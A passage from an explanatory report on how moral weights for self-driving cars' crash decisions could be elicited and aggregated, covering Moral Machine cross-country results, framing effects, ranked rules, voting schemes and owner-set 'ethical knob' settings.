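Guessing is also a low standard. Gros and colleagues measured agreement between participants at 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the two actions were about equally popular overall, two participants who saw the same question gave the same answer roughly 64% of the time. The models therefore predicted a person's choice about as well as another participant's answer would have. By the same rough calculation, always predicting the most popular answer to each question would have been right between 65% and 77% of the time. No single set of weights could do better than that, because people disagreed.

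A car needs weights that also work in situations nobody has been asked about, so a list of answers is not enough. The experiment did not test whether its weights work in such situations. The researchers repeatedly set aside a fifth of the answers, fitted the models to the rest and tried to predict the missing fifth. The group sizes show that the researchers divided the data by individual answer rather than by question, so the models had almost certainly been fitted to other people's answers to the same questions. A better test would set aside all the answers to some questions.

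The sample was also narrow. Four-fifths of the participants were aged 18 to 24, and only 8% got around mainly by car, while 36% cycled. The work shows that the method is feasible, as Gros and colleagues claim, but it does not provide numbers for a car to use.

### Asking about risk directly

Even perfect coefficients from this experiment would not fit the planner's formula. The formula multiplies each person's risk by a moral weight, but the questions presented outcomes as certain and left out whether the victim was a cyclist, a pedestrian or a passenger.

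A panel could instead vary the risks. In one question, the choice might be between a 2% risk of serious injury to a cyclist and a 3% risk of the same injury to a car occupant, and other questions would change both numbers. Suppose that in the fitted logit model, each percentage point of risk lowers utility by 0.8 if it falls on the cyclist and by 0.4 if it falls on the occupant. The cyclist's weight relative to the occupant's is then 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2.

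A ratio also has the advantage of staying about the same when people answer carelessly. Carelessness makes the random term matter more, which shrinks all the coefficients towards zero in similar proportion. In the simulator study by Sütfeld and colleagues, the range of values halved when people had one second instead of four. They may have cared less about the differences between obstacles, or they may only have pressed the wrong key more often.

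The weight doesn't show how divided people are. In the example, the cyclist's risk scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the occupant's scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The difference of 0.4 means about 60% of people would put the risk on the occupant, but a car with a cyclist weight of 2 would do so every time. The catalogue should therefore record the split beside the weight, because a 60% majority is a much weaker reason for the car's choice than a 95% majority.

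### How the question changes the answer

People's choices also depend on who they imagine being, how long they have to decide and what the picture looks like. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) tested this in seven studies in the United States and Denmark. Participants saw scenes like those in the Moral Machine survey and chose whether the car should kill its passenger or a pedestrian.

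In the first study, with one person on each side, 36.5% of participants sacrificed the pedestrian when they had 30 seconds to decide, and 21.5% did so when they had five. The odds of sparing the pedestrian were therefore 1.7 to 1 with 30 seconds and 3.7 to 1 with five. On a logit scale, the shorter time limit more than doubled the pedestrian's advantage over the passenger, from 0.55 to 1.30.

Perspective could change which side the majority chose. In the last study, 128 people in a Danish laboratory each judged 28 scenes from three points of view. Those with plenty of time decided against the pedestrian side in 43% of choices made from the pedestrian's point of view, 50% from an observer's and 58% from a passenger's.

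Asking people to be neutral observers may not remove the bias. In the online studies, observers answered much like people who imagined themselves as passengers. Frank and colleagues think this is because most of their participants often travelled by car. Observers recruited on a campus where most people cycle might show the opposite bias.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) reports an earlier finding that is compatible with this one, although the two seem to conflict. Participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, even when they imagined themselves inside with their own child. When many lives are at stake on one side, a change of perspective may not change which option the majority prefers. But it can still change the size of that majority, and therefore the weight.

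Small details of a drawing also changed people's choices. When Frank and colleagues moved the passenger from the left front seat to the back, the share of people who sacrificed the pedestrian rose from 18% to 45% among those who imagined being the passenger. The car had no steering wheel, so the passenger had no more control in one seat than in the other. In another study, participants were less likely to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on red, but the researchers then realized that people might have thought the red light was for the car. With clearer lights, crossing on red multiplied the odds of being sacrificed by 3.6. A panel that relied on the unclear drawing would have given pedestrians extra weight for breaking the rules.

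In other experiments, the format made less difference. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared text with realistic scenes, headsets with ordinary screens, and short time limits with longer ones. Participants spared children about 90% of the time, women about 60% and elderly people about 10%, with only small differences between formats. The main exception was that in one of the two experiments, realistic scenes led participants to value elderly people more highly than text did. Strong preferences seem to stay the same across formats, while close calls, such as one pedestrian against one passenger, change more easily, and a catalogue needs weights mostly for these close calls.

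The newest comparison, *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), also found modest effects. It showed drawings to 103 people and 3D animations of the same scenes to 101 others, and both groups rated each attribute's relevance from 1 to 5. In ordinary driving, the average rating for damage to the car was 3.8 with drawings and 3.1 with animations. In critical scenes, the average rating for the pedestrian's responsibility was 3.1 with drawings and 3.6 with animations. People who watched animations were also more likely to see ordinary driving as dangerous, which could lead them to answer questions about it as if they were about a crash. But the two groups took part about a year apart, so the format may not be the only reason for the differences.

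A panel sets its weights months in advance, so of these conditions it should use the ones that give people time to think. Sütfeld and colleagues argued in 2017 that a car's ethics should match the decisions people make in the same context, which might seem to favour realistic scenes and little time. However, when one lane was empty, their participants still hit the obstacle in the other lane 12% of the time with one second to decide, compared with 3% with four seconds. Nobody would want a car to copy those mistakes, and the researchers saw them as a reason to let software decide.

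To show how perspective affects the weights, the panel could assign equal numbers of people to imagine being the cyclist, the pedestrian and the passenger, and publish the weight from each group. If the passenger group's answers imply a cyclist weight of 1.4 and the cyclist group's imply 2.6, the panel should defend the average of 2 as a compromise between two interested parties.

### When a rule should come before the weights

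Gros and colleagues' car would first sort each action by physical harm, with no injury or a minor one in the low group and severe injury or death in the high group. If the two actions fall in different groups, the car takes the less harmful one, whatever the other attributes are. It uses the weights only when both actions are in the same group.

The researchers built this rule in rather than estimating it. None of their questions offered a choice between the groups, because they expected physical harm to outweigh everything else, as it had in a pilot with ten people. They were probably right, but the experiment can't confirm it. The rule also didn't fix the bus lane case, since severe injury and death are both in the high group. A further rule, that a car may commit a minor breach of traffic law to save a life, would fix it. That rule would also match the priorities Suryana and colleagues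 derived from their experts, which put the safety of vulnerable road users before regulation.

A ranked rule is safer than a weight when no amount of the lower-ranked consideration could justify sacrificing the higher-ranked one. Weighted harms add up, so a large enough quantity of a lesser harm can lead to a conclusion nobody intended. Suppose a panel decides that €10,000 of damage is as bad as a 1% risk of serious injury. Losing a €1 million cargo would then be as bad as a certain serious injury, even though the weighting might seem reasonable for a dented car. A rule that puts people before property, as German law requires when life is at stake, avoids this.

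Ranking is also safer when a panel is confident about the order but not the numbers. The 2025 coefficients for legality and death are an example. A strict order between the two might be too simple, but a poorly estimated coefficient could not then reverse their priority.

Ranked rules work less well when a car must choose between people or when the risks are small. Two paths almost never carry exactly the same risk of death, so a car that ranked minimizing that risk first would decide almost every case by that rule, and the other entries in its catalogue would have almost no effect.

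The obvious remedy is to ignore small differences, but this can make the car's preferences go round in a circle. Suppose the rule ignores any difference in risk below one in a million and then chooses the faster path:

| Path | Risk of serious injury, per million trips | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.0 | 20 seconds |
| Medium | 1.8 | 10 seconds |
| Fast | 2.6 | None |

Medium beats slow, because the risks differ by only 0.8 and medium is quicker. Fast beats medium for the same reason. But slow beats fast, because those risks differ by 1.6. The car's choice would depend on which paths it compared first.

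A fixed limit, like the maximum risk in the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, avoids the circularity. If the limit is two in a million, the car rules out the fast path and uses its weights to choose between the other two. However, a path with a risk of 2.01 in a million loses to one at 1.99 even if it is much quicker. When the rule puts safety before speed, a small error in a risk estimate near the limit only delays the passenger. Weights are the better choice when the rule ranks one person's safety above another's, because the same error could then decide which of them the car endangers.

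## How moral judgements about crashes differ between countries

The simulator studies and choice experiments that produce weights have mostly recruited Europeans and Americans, many of them students. If people elsewhere judge crashes differently, those weights could be wrong for a car in Jakarta or Lima. The largest body of evidence comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

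### The task

Each visitor sees a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. One picture shows who dies if the car stays on course, another shows who dies if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they think is better. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on red, while swerving kills the car's three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy).

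A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test the effects of species, number of victims, age, sex, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each factor. In every dilemma, the software also randomly varies whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These three bring the total to nine factors, which give about 26 million possible dilemmas. The last dilemma is completely random.

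Some factors are narrower or broader than their names suggest. "Status" compares executives with homeless people, and "species" compares people with cats and dogs. "Age" combines comparisons of children with adults, adults with the elderly, and children with the elderly, so the age result does not apply directly to a catalogue entry about children.

### From clicks to an average effect

For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated an average effect. This is the probability that participants spared a group with one characteristic minus the probability that they spared a group with the opposite one, averaged over everything else that varied.

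In an invented example, participants spare the younger group in 85% of dilemmas where only its members are crossing legally, in 75% where there are no signals, and in 60% where only the older group is crossing legally. If the three situations count equally, participants spare the younger group 73% of the time and the older group 27%, so the effect of age is about 0.47. The real website showed scenes without signals more often than the others, so the researchers reweighted the answers. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues explain this correction in the supplement to *The Moral Machine Experiment*.

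One group lives only if the other dies, so each effect can be converted into a share of choices. An effect of 0.49 means that participants chose one side about 75% of the time. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the global effects below. The ranges across countries are approximate readings from scatter plots in the supplement.

| Preference | Global effect | Share of choices | Range of effects across countries |
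|---|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 | 79% | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| More people over fewer | 0.51 | 76% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 75% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | 68% | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 68% | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% | 0 to 0.3 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% | 0 to 0.2 |
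| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% | 0 to 0.1 |

The order of the preferences depends partly on the study's design. For example, the age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one. The researchers expect that if they had included an equal number of dilemmas between similar groups, the effects of species, age, status, fitness and sex would have halved, while those of legality, swerving and being a passenger would have grown. Legality would then rank well above status instead of level with it.

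These effects are not moral weights, because the dilemmas presented every death as certain. Some of the answers would also be embarrassing to include in a catalogue. For example, participants were less likely to spare a lone criminal than a lone dog.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. They converted these into standard scores, which show how far each country is from the average across countries. Clustering software then started with each country in its own group and repeatedly merged the two most similar groups, and the researchers stopped the merging when three groups remained.

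| Cluster | Members include | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger preference for staying on course |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for younger people and for higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some places with French influence | Stronger preference for younger people, higher status, women and fit people; weaker preference for people over pets |

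The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

The clusters partly match known cultural regions. Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine groups and paired each group with one of the nine regions on a well-known cultural map. They found that 54% of the countries belonged to the region paired with their group, far more than when they assigned countries at random. Among the mismatches, Vietnam and Tunisia were in the same group as Britain and Canada, and Brazil was with Poland and Russia instead of Argentina and Peru.

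The division into three clusters is also less firm than it looks on the published map. On one of the researchers' two tests of how cleanly the clusters separate, a different merging rule did better whenever there were fewer than ten clusters. The names "Western", "Eastern" and "Southern" are a convenient summary, but a panel in Brazil could not assume that its neighbours' results apply to Brazil.

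### Stronger preferences and opposite preferences

Two countries can differ in the strength of a preference or in its direction. If participants spare the younger group in 80% of choices in one country and 70% in another, most choices in both countries still favour the younger group. If the second figure were 40%, the preference would be reversed, and a car that followed the first country's preference would go against most choices made in the second.

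None of the first five preferences in the table of effects reverses in any of the 130 countries. For age, the range of 0.4 to 0.6 means that participants spared younger people in about 70% to 80% of choices. The difference looks larger in the published chart of the clusters because the chart uses standard scores, which compare each country with the others. A gap of a few percentage points can therefore look large if most countries are close together.

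Only the weak preferences could reverse from one country to another. Participants favoured women in nearly all countries, but the effect was close to zero in some. The same is true of the preferences for pedestrians and for staying on course. An estimate slightly below zero might mean that a country has a different moral outlook, or that it had too few respondents for a reliable estimate.

The smallest national sample had 101 people. If each completed one session, that country's age effect is estimated from 202 answers, and a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about ±0.12. That interval is wider than the whole range of age effects across countries, so some of that range is probably due to chance. The largest national sample had 448,125 people and almost no sampling error. A panel using a country's result should therefore check the country's sample size before looking at its cluster.

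### Institutions and income

Awad and colleagues also tested whether the preferences vary with a country's economy and institutions. They used rank correlations, where 1 means countries rank in the same order on both measures and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Countries with more… | …had a stronger preference for sparing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | The larger group | 0.50 |
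| Individualism | Younger people | 0.43 |
| Economic inequality | People of higher status | 0.41 |
| Income per person | People crossing legally | 0.34 |
| Rule of law | People crossing legally | 0.30 |
| Equality between the sexes in health and survival | Women | 0.29 |

These correlations suggest that the answers are not purely random, since random answers would not correlate with income or inequality. But the correlations are too weak to predict what people in a particular country think. The differences are also small. If one country's rule-of-law score is one standard deviation higher than another's, the preference for people crossing legally is typically only 3.4 percentage points stronger. Another problem is that the measure of individualism rests largely on surveys of IBM employees.

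The reasons behind the correlations matter more to a panel than their size. Awad and colleagues suggest that where institutions are weak, people see rules broken more often and are more tolerant of jaywalkers. That tolerance could be a sensible local judgement, since a pedestrian may have no legal way to cross a road with no working crossing lights.

The stronger preference for sparing high-status people in unequal countries is harder to respect. People who live with inequality may come to accept it. The supplement also suggests that well-off people, who were probably overrepresented in the sample, especially in unequal countries, may have favoured people like themselves. Either way, it would be wrong to build the preference into a country's cars, because a homeless person could fairly object that society had treated him badly and that the cars were now programmed to do the same.

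### Who took part

The Moral Machine's participants selected themselves by finding the website and choosing to play. Of those who filled in the optional demographic survey, about 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match census data on age, sex, income and education, to test how much the makeup of the sample mattered. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the preference for pedestrians over passengers. That exception matters for a catalogue because nearly every manoeuvre in ordinary traffic divides risk between the people inside the car and the people outside it.

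Reweighting also required the researchers to assume that a woman of 60 who plays an online game about car crashes thinks like other women of 60 with the same income and education. They did not repeat the reweighting for the other 129 countries. They argue that their sample resembles the people likely to buy self-driving cars first. That may be true, but many of the people the cars could hit will never buy one.

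Disagreement within countries is another reason for caution. The researchers compared 492,921 respondents by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and no group reversed any of the nine preferences; men, for example, also favoured women, but less strongly than women did. Yet in a typical country, about a quarter of choices spared the older group over the younger one, and that share differs by only about ten percentage points between the countries at the two ends of the range. Some of those choices reflect other features of the dilemma, because a participant may spare an older group that is crossing legally or that the car would hit only by swerving. Even so, someone's country is a poor guide to how that person would answer a particular dilemma.

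### Pictures and words

The website was available in ten languages. Pairs of bilingual speakers translated the text from English and then back again to catch errors. The website had no Indonesian, Hindi, Urdu or Turkish version, so many participants in countries where these languages are spoken must have used a foreign language or relied on the pictures.

Language could have created false clusters. France and several former French colonies gave similar answers, possibly because of a quirk in the French text. To check this, Awad and colleagues repeated the clustering without answers from people who had opened the written descriptions. The three clusters reappeared with only small changes, mostly among countries with French connections. Spain also falls in a different cluster from most of Spanish-speaking America, which is further evidence that a shared language is not enough to put countries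 in the same cluster.

This check doesn't show that the pictures mean the same thing everywhere. A small drawing of an executive or a homeless person relies on clothes and props that may be easier to recognise in Boston than in Phnom Penh. All the effects were larger among participants who had read the descriptions, which suggests that some of the others had not recognised the characters. A country where more people misread the drawings would seem to care less about status or fitness than other countries, even if opinions were identical. Comparisons of age and number are probably safer, since most people can tell a child from an adult and count up to five characters.

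### Offering equal treatment

The Moral Machine made people choose between two outcomes, so someone who thought a car should ignore sex had no way to say so. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested what happens when people can state that view directly.

Researchers asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, taking one factor at a time. About half had to choose between two options, such as killing children to save elderly people or killing elderly people to save children. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. That third option did not mention killing, which might have made it more attractive, so the researchers reworded it for another 843 Americans. The new wording said the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the factor being tested. The results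 for age and number come from the study's supplement, as Paulo and colleagues report them.

| Answer | Forced choice | "Treat equally" available | Reworded option available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save children over elderly people | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| Treat both ages the same | Not available | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Save more people | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
| Treat both numbers the same | Not available | 39.7% | 17.9% |

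The change was even greater for sex. When forced to choose, 87.7% would save women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was offered, and 92.6% chose it when the option was reworded. However, 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law even when the reworded option was available. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, sex and status.

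In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording, pointing out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately and attract far fewer votes. They also note that the rewording alone reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

Their reply also includes new data from sliders that Moral Machine visitors could set after a session to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for people over pets, more lives, younger people and legal crossing remained strong. The most common setting for sex, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course was the midpoint. Slider settings clearly differed from choices in the dilemmas only for status, where users had favoured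 executives in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider.

The sliders are weaker evidence than they seem. Each one started at a position that the website had estimated from the user's choices, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that people didn't want to contradict those choices. Awad and colleagues looked separately at users who had moved each slider and found the same pattern, but a person who moves a slider may still be influenced by where it started.

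Both sides found that most people would save the larger group, and that people mostly want cars to ignore sex, fitness and status. They disagree mainly about age, where people's answers depend on how researchers ask the question.

A forced choice can hide differences between countries as well as create them. If people in two countries spare the younger group 80% of the time when they have to choose, the Moral Machine would show no difference between them. But given a third option, 75% might choose equal treatment in one country and only 20% in the other. All of Bigman and Gray's participants lived in the United States or Britain, so their results cannot show how popular equal treatment would be in the Eastern and Southern clusters.

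### What equal treatment would mean

The option "treat both equally" also doesn't specify what a car should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that people who choose this option want impartiality, which only means that victims' personal characteristics must not influence the decision. A car could meet that requirement by choosing at random, by alternating between staying on course and swerving, or by always staying on course.

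Choosing at random and always staying on course can lead to different deaths. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside it, a random choice gives each of them the same chance of surviving, but staying on course kills the woman. Staying on course is impartial because it would kill anyone in her position, but it doesn't give her and the man equal chances.

The researchers asked participants to rate each of the three rules in dilemmas about age, sex and status. Impartiality was the main preference, and staying on course was the most attractive rule. Staying on course had the smallest effect of all nine factors in the Moral Machine, but participants there had to decide whether to stay on course at the expense of children or of a larger group. People seem to favour staying on course when no other reason counts, but not as a reason to override others. This preference also fits the proposal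 that a car facing an unavoidable crash should brake hard and keep to its lane.

### Sacrificing one person in 42 countries

Another international study also found support for saving the larger group. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) collected 70,000 responses in ten languages to three versions of the trolley problem. In the standard version, diverting the tram saves five people but kills one person on a side track. In the second, the side track loops back to the five, so the tram stops only because it hits the one person. In the third, a bystander has to push a large man off a bridge into the tram's path to save the five.

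People in every country studied were more willing to divert the tram than to push the man, but the strength of these preferences varied a good deal between countries. According to *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021), about four-fifths of participants generally approve of diverting the tram and only about half approve of pushing the man. A swerving car is more like the diverted tram, because the person it hits plays no part in saving the others.

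People were more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save five in countries with low relational mobility, where it is hard to leave one set of friends and partners and find another. Awad and colleagues suggest that refusing to sacrifice someone shows others that you are loyal, which matters more if you cannot easily replace them. *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance of such a sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, although this explanation predicts that people in small, settled communities would be especially reluctant. One community cannot refute a pattern across 42 countries, but the result shows the risk of guessing the views of people whom online surveys rarely reach.

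### Which differences could change an entry

A difference in moral judgements between countries should change a catalogue entry only if it is clearly larger than the measurement error, persists when researchers reword the question, and is one the car is allowed to act on.

The Eastern and Southern clusters probably do differ in how strongly they prefer to spare younger people, because the gap is large compared with other differences and fits what researchers know about attitudes to older people. But most Americans and Britons abandoned their preference for children when they could choose equal treatment, and the gap between the clusters might not persist if people there had the same option. German law also forbids the use of age in such crashes. Differences in preferences based on sex, fitness and status are even less usable, since people tend to reject these preferences when they can do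 so openly.

For other entries, the evidence gives no reason to vary the rule between countries. In every country measured, participants put people before pets and larger groups before smaller ones. The preference for people over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, but that does not justify a higher weight for dogs there, because participants compared a dead dog with a dead person, not with a risk to a passenger. The preference for people crossing legally was about the same in all three clusters, so a panel that decides to count legality has no good evidence for counting it more in one cluster than in another.

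Most catalogues would first need a weight for pedestrians against passengers, but this is among the least certain results, and a panel cannot take the number from the Moral Machine for any country. The effect was small everywhere, did not differ between clusters, and was the only result affected by reweighting the American sample. Earlier experiments in the United States and Denmark also found that the majority could switch sides depending on whether people imagined being the pedestrian or the passenger.

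None of these differences has therefore been measured well enough to change an entry in the catalogue. A study much smaller than the one that collected 40 million decisions could measure them properly. If 70% of people in one country and 80% in another would give the same answer, a random sample of about 300 people in each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Interviewers would have to work in the local language, check that people understood the pictures, offer equal treatment as an answer, and ask about risks instead of certain deaths.

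## One catalogue for every country or several

No survey has yet measured a difference between countries well enough to justify changing a catalogue entry, but national rules already differ, for instance on age. A carmaker that sells in many countries could use one catalogue worldwide, add national entries to a shared core, take its weights from a vote, or let each owner choose. The choice depends partly on how one interprets moral disagreement between countries.

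### Disagreement and relativism

A survey showing that people in two countries judge a crash differently cannot establish that each country's judgement is right for that country. That claim is a form of moral relativism, the view that a moral judgement is right or wrong only by the standards of some society.

Savulescu and colleagues point out that most people once believed that women should be subordinate or that white people were superior, and that in some places almost everybody did. A relativist has to accept that these beliefs were right for the societies that held them, and that the first people there to object were mistaken. Relativism alone also doesn't determine which society's standards apply when, for example, a car in Tokyo endangers a tourist from Lima.

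People can object to rich countries imposing their values on others through car software without being relativists. The objection, which is part of relativism's appeal, rests on a moral principle meant for everyone. A country may also need its own entries for reasons that any outsider could accept, such as a lack of working crossing lights. Where several weights are equally reasonable, the people who use the roads should choose among them.

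### A worldwide catalogue or a shared core

A single worldwide catalogue would protect people the same way wherever they travelled, and manufacturers would have to test only one version. Savulescu and colleagues think that agreement across cultures gives a moral intuition some support, as long as nobody has shown the intuition to be a bias. An entry that puts people before pets is therefore a good candidate for a worldwide catalogue.

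Close calls are harder to cover with one catalogue for every country. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that one set of parameters for their planner may not suit every country, culture or even individual. A worldwide catalogue would also have to obey every country's law, which would be impossible if one country required an entry that another prohibited.

A shared core with national additions avoids this problem. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for learned driving systems. The starting point is a general model that has learned to drive in simulation. In each country, human experts rate possible paths from 0 to 1 for desirability. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and engineers use it to adjust the general model to that country. Similar countries, such as those in the European Union, could share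 a version. Nobody has tested the idea yet, and Ullrich and colleagues don't know how many scenarios a country would need.

Relying on expert ratings has a drawback for a catalogue, because nobody has to write out the legal, cultural and ethical requirements, though proponents see this as an advantage. An expert who rates a path 0.3 because it passes close to a child doesn't record whether the problem was the child's unpredictability, the local law or the value of a young life. A country could instead write its entries first and use expert ratings to check them.

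Many of the differences between countries have nothing to do with moral weights. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a way for cars to learn local driving culture from a small amount of data. Ullrich and colleagues note that a defensive driving style may work well among cautious drivers but badly among aggressive ones. A car needs information about local driving styles to predict what others will do, but those styles don't make anyone's safety count for more or less.

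There should be limits on how far a car follows local driving customs. One expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed insisted that a car should obey the law at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore it. The same expert would let a car depart from the speed limit to match surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit was more dangerous. Both answers put safety before custom, and that would be a sensible rule for the shared core.

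### Taking the weights from a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, propose settling crash dilemmas by a kind of election. They used data from the Moral Machine, in which 1,303,778 people had compared 18,254,285 pairs of outcomes. Their method has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. Each outcome has 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 kinds of character, and how many there are in total.
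2. Software fits a separate set of weights to each voter's answers, using a close relative of the logit model.
3. The software averages the voters' weights, because a car has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency.
4. In a crash, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score.

The car would take the last step only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and no law settled the matter.

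When there are three or more options, different voting rules can produce different winners. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that their averaged model avoids this problem. Under that model, any rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never counts extra support against an outcome, will accept the outcome with the highest average score.

To check how much the averaging distorts the result, they compared the car's choice in 3,000 test cases with the winner of a simulated election among the individual voters' models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This shows that the average summarizes the models well, but it doesn't show that the models describe the voters accurately. Each person answered only about 14 questions, so many different sets of 23 weights would fit the same answers. In a simulation with 20 features and 30 answers per voter,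 the fitted models picked the right winner only 74.6% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many voters, which may well happen with random errors but won't happen with a bias that most voters share.

Averaging scores can also overrule a majority, because people who answer very consistently have more influence than others. In an invented example, three people vote on whether a car should spare a cyclist or its passenger. Two have a score of −0.8 for sparing the cyclist, so each would choose the passenger about 79% of the time. The third has a score of +2 and would choose the cyclist about 98% of the time. The average score is about +0.13, so the car spares the cyclist, although the passenger would get about 53% of the votes.

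Opposite views can cancel out too. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives the example of two people who both want fewer deaths, but one would sacrifice pedestrians before passengers and the other would do the reverse. Averaging their views keeps the preference for fewer deaths, but the weight given to pedestrians versus passengers could end up near zero. The car would then treat that choice as unimportant, even though both people cared about it.

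Someone also has to decide who votes and on what. In a single worldwide vote, countries with many internet users would outvote the rest. The Moral Machine's designers chose the features, and Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether sex and profession should count. The designers were clearly right to leave out race, but they decided this without a vote, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that the omission is also an ethical choice because it departs from people's actual preferences.

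According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), one of the Moral Machine's creators said its purpose was purely descriptive. The voting system turns a description of what people prefer into an instruction for cars, and that step needs its own argument. Newer methods also need one. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes learning crash decisions from human feedback, with one version based on utilitarianism and another on Kantian ethics, so somebody still has to choose between them.

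### Letting the owner choose

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, would leave the choice to the person in the car. Their knob has an altruistic setting that favours other people, an impartial one, and an egoistic one that favours the passengers. The person can also choose any point between the extremes, and the weights for a passenger and an outsider always add up to 1.

Suppose a passenger gives her own life a weight of 0.6 and a stranger's 0.4, so hers counts 1.5 times as much. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. The weighted risks are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying on course, so the car swerves because that risk is lower. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the weighted risk of staying on course would be 0.28 and the car would not swerve, although an impartial car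 still would.

The legal case for the knob rests on the defence of necessity, which can excuse people who harm others to escape a serious danger that they didn't create. A human driver can often use this defence. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance may not be able to use it, because he is in no danger, but a passenger who sets the knob might. She could still owe compensation, and Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. They also think the law would have to limit selfishness. At a setting of 0.95 in the passenger's favour, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose the passenger to a 10% risk of death. If the manufacturer let her choose an illegal setting, it would be liable too.

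The main problem arises when everyone has a knob. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović describes Gogoll and Müller's argument that this would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a worse result for all. In the table, which uses invented figures, an owner who switches to the egoistic setting lowers her own risk of death by 1 in a million per year. If everyone else switches, her risk rises by 2 in a million.

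| One owner's yearly risk of death, per million | Everyone else impartial | Everyone else egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| She is impartial | 10 | 12 |
| She is egoistic | 9 | 11 |

An owner is safer with the egoistic setting, whatever the others do. If all owners choose it, each ends up with a risk of 11 instead of 10. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one setting on all cars.

Surveys suggest that many owners would set the knob to favour themselves. Savulescu and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of participants preferred cars to save the most lives. But when participants rated their willingness to buy from 1 to 100, they gave 50 to a car that protected them and their families and 19 to one that would sacrifice them. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* similarly distinguishes between the algorithms people accept as citizens and those they accept as car owners.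 A compulsory impartial setting might therefore put buyers off, and more people could die if that kept human drivers, who are more dangerous, on the road.

Bracanović rejects both personal and compulsory settings because he thinks either would use some people merely as a means to save others. He wants cars to have no rule for choosing between lives. A car can do without one in a crash, where it can just brake, but not in ordinary traffic. When Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated a left turn at a junction, a car that minimised only its own risk turned before another vehicle arrived, while a car that counted everyone's risk stopped and let the vehicle pass. The car needs some rule for making that turn, and the risk to the person in the other vehicle should not depend on a setting chosen by a stranger. Owners could still choose settings that affect only themselves, such as the route.

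### Prejudice and legitimacy

A popular preference may be a prejudice, so it would be a mistake to program it into cars just because it is popular. The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine's work "useless", and Peter Singer has argued that we should set aside our judgements about particular cases. Savulescu and colleagues reply that philosophers have no agreed theory to use instead. They add that philosophers' theories also rest on intuitions, which may be unusual, so ignoring the public would put "the tyranny of the unusual few" in place of the tyranny of the majority.

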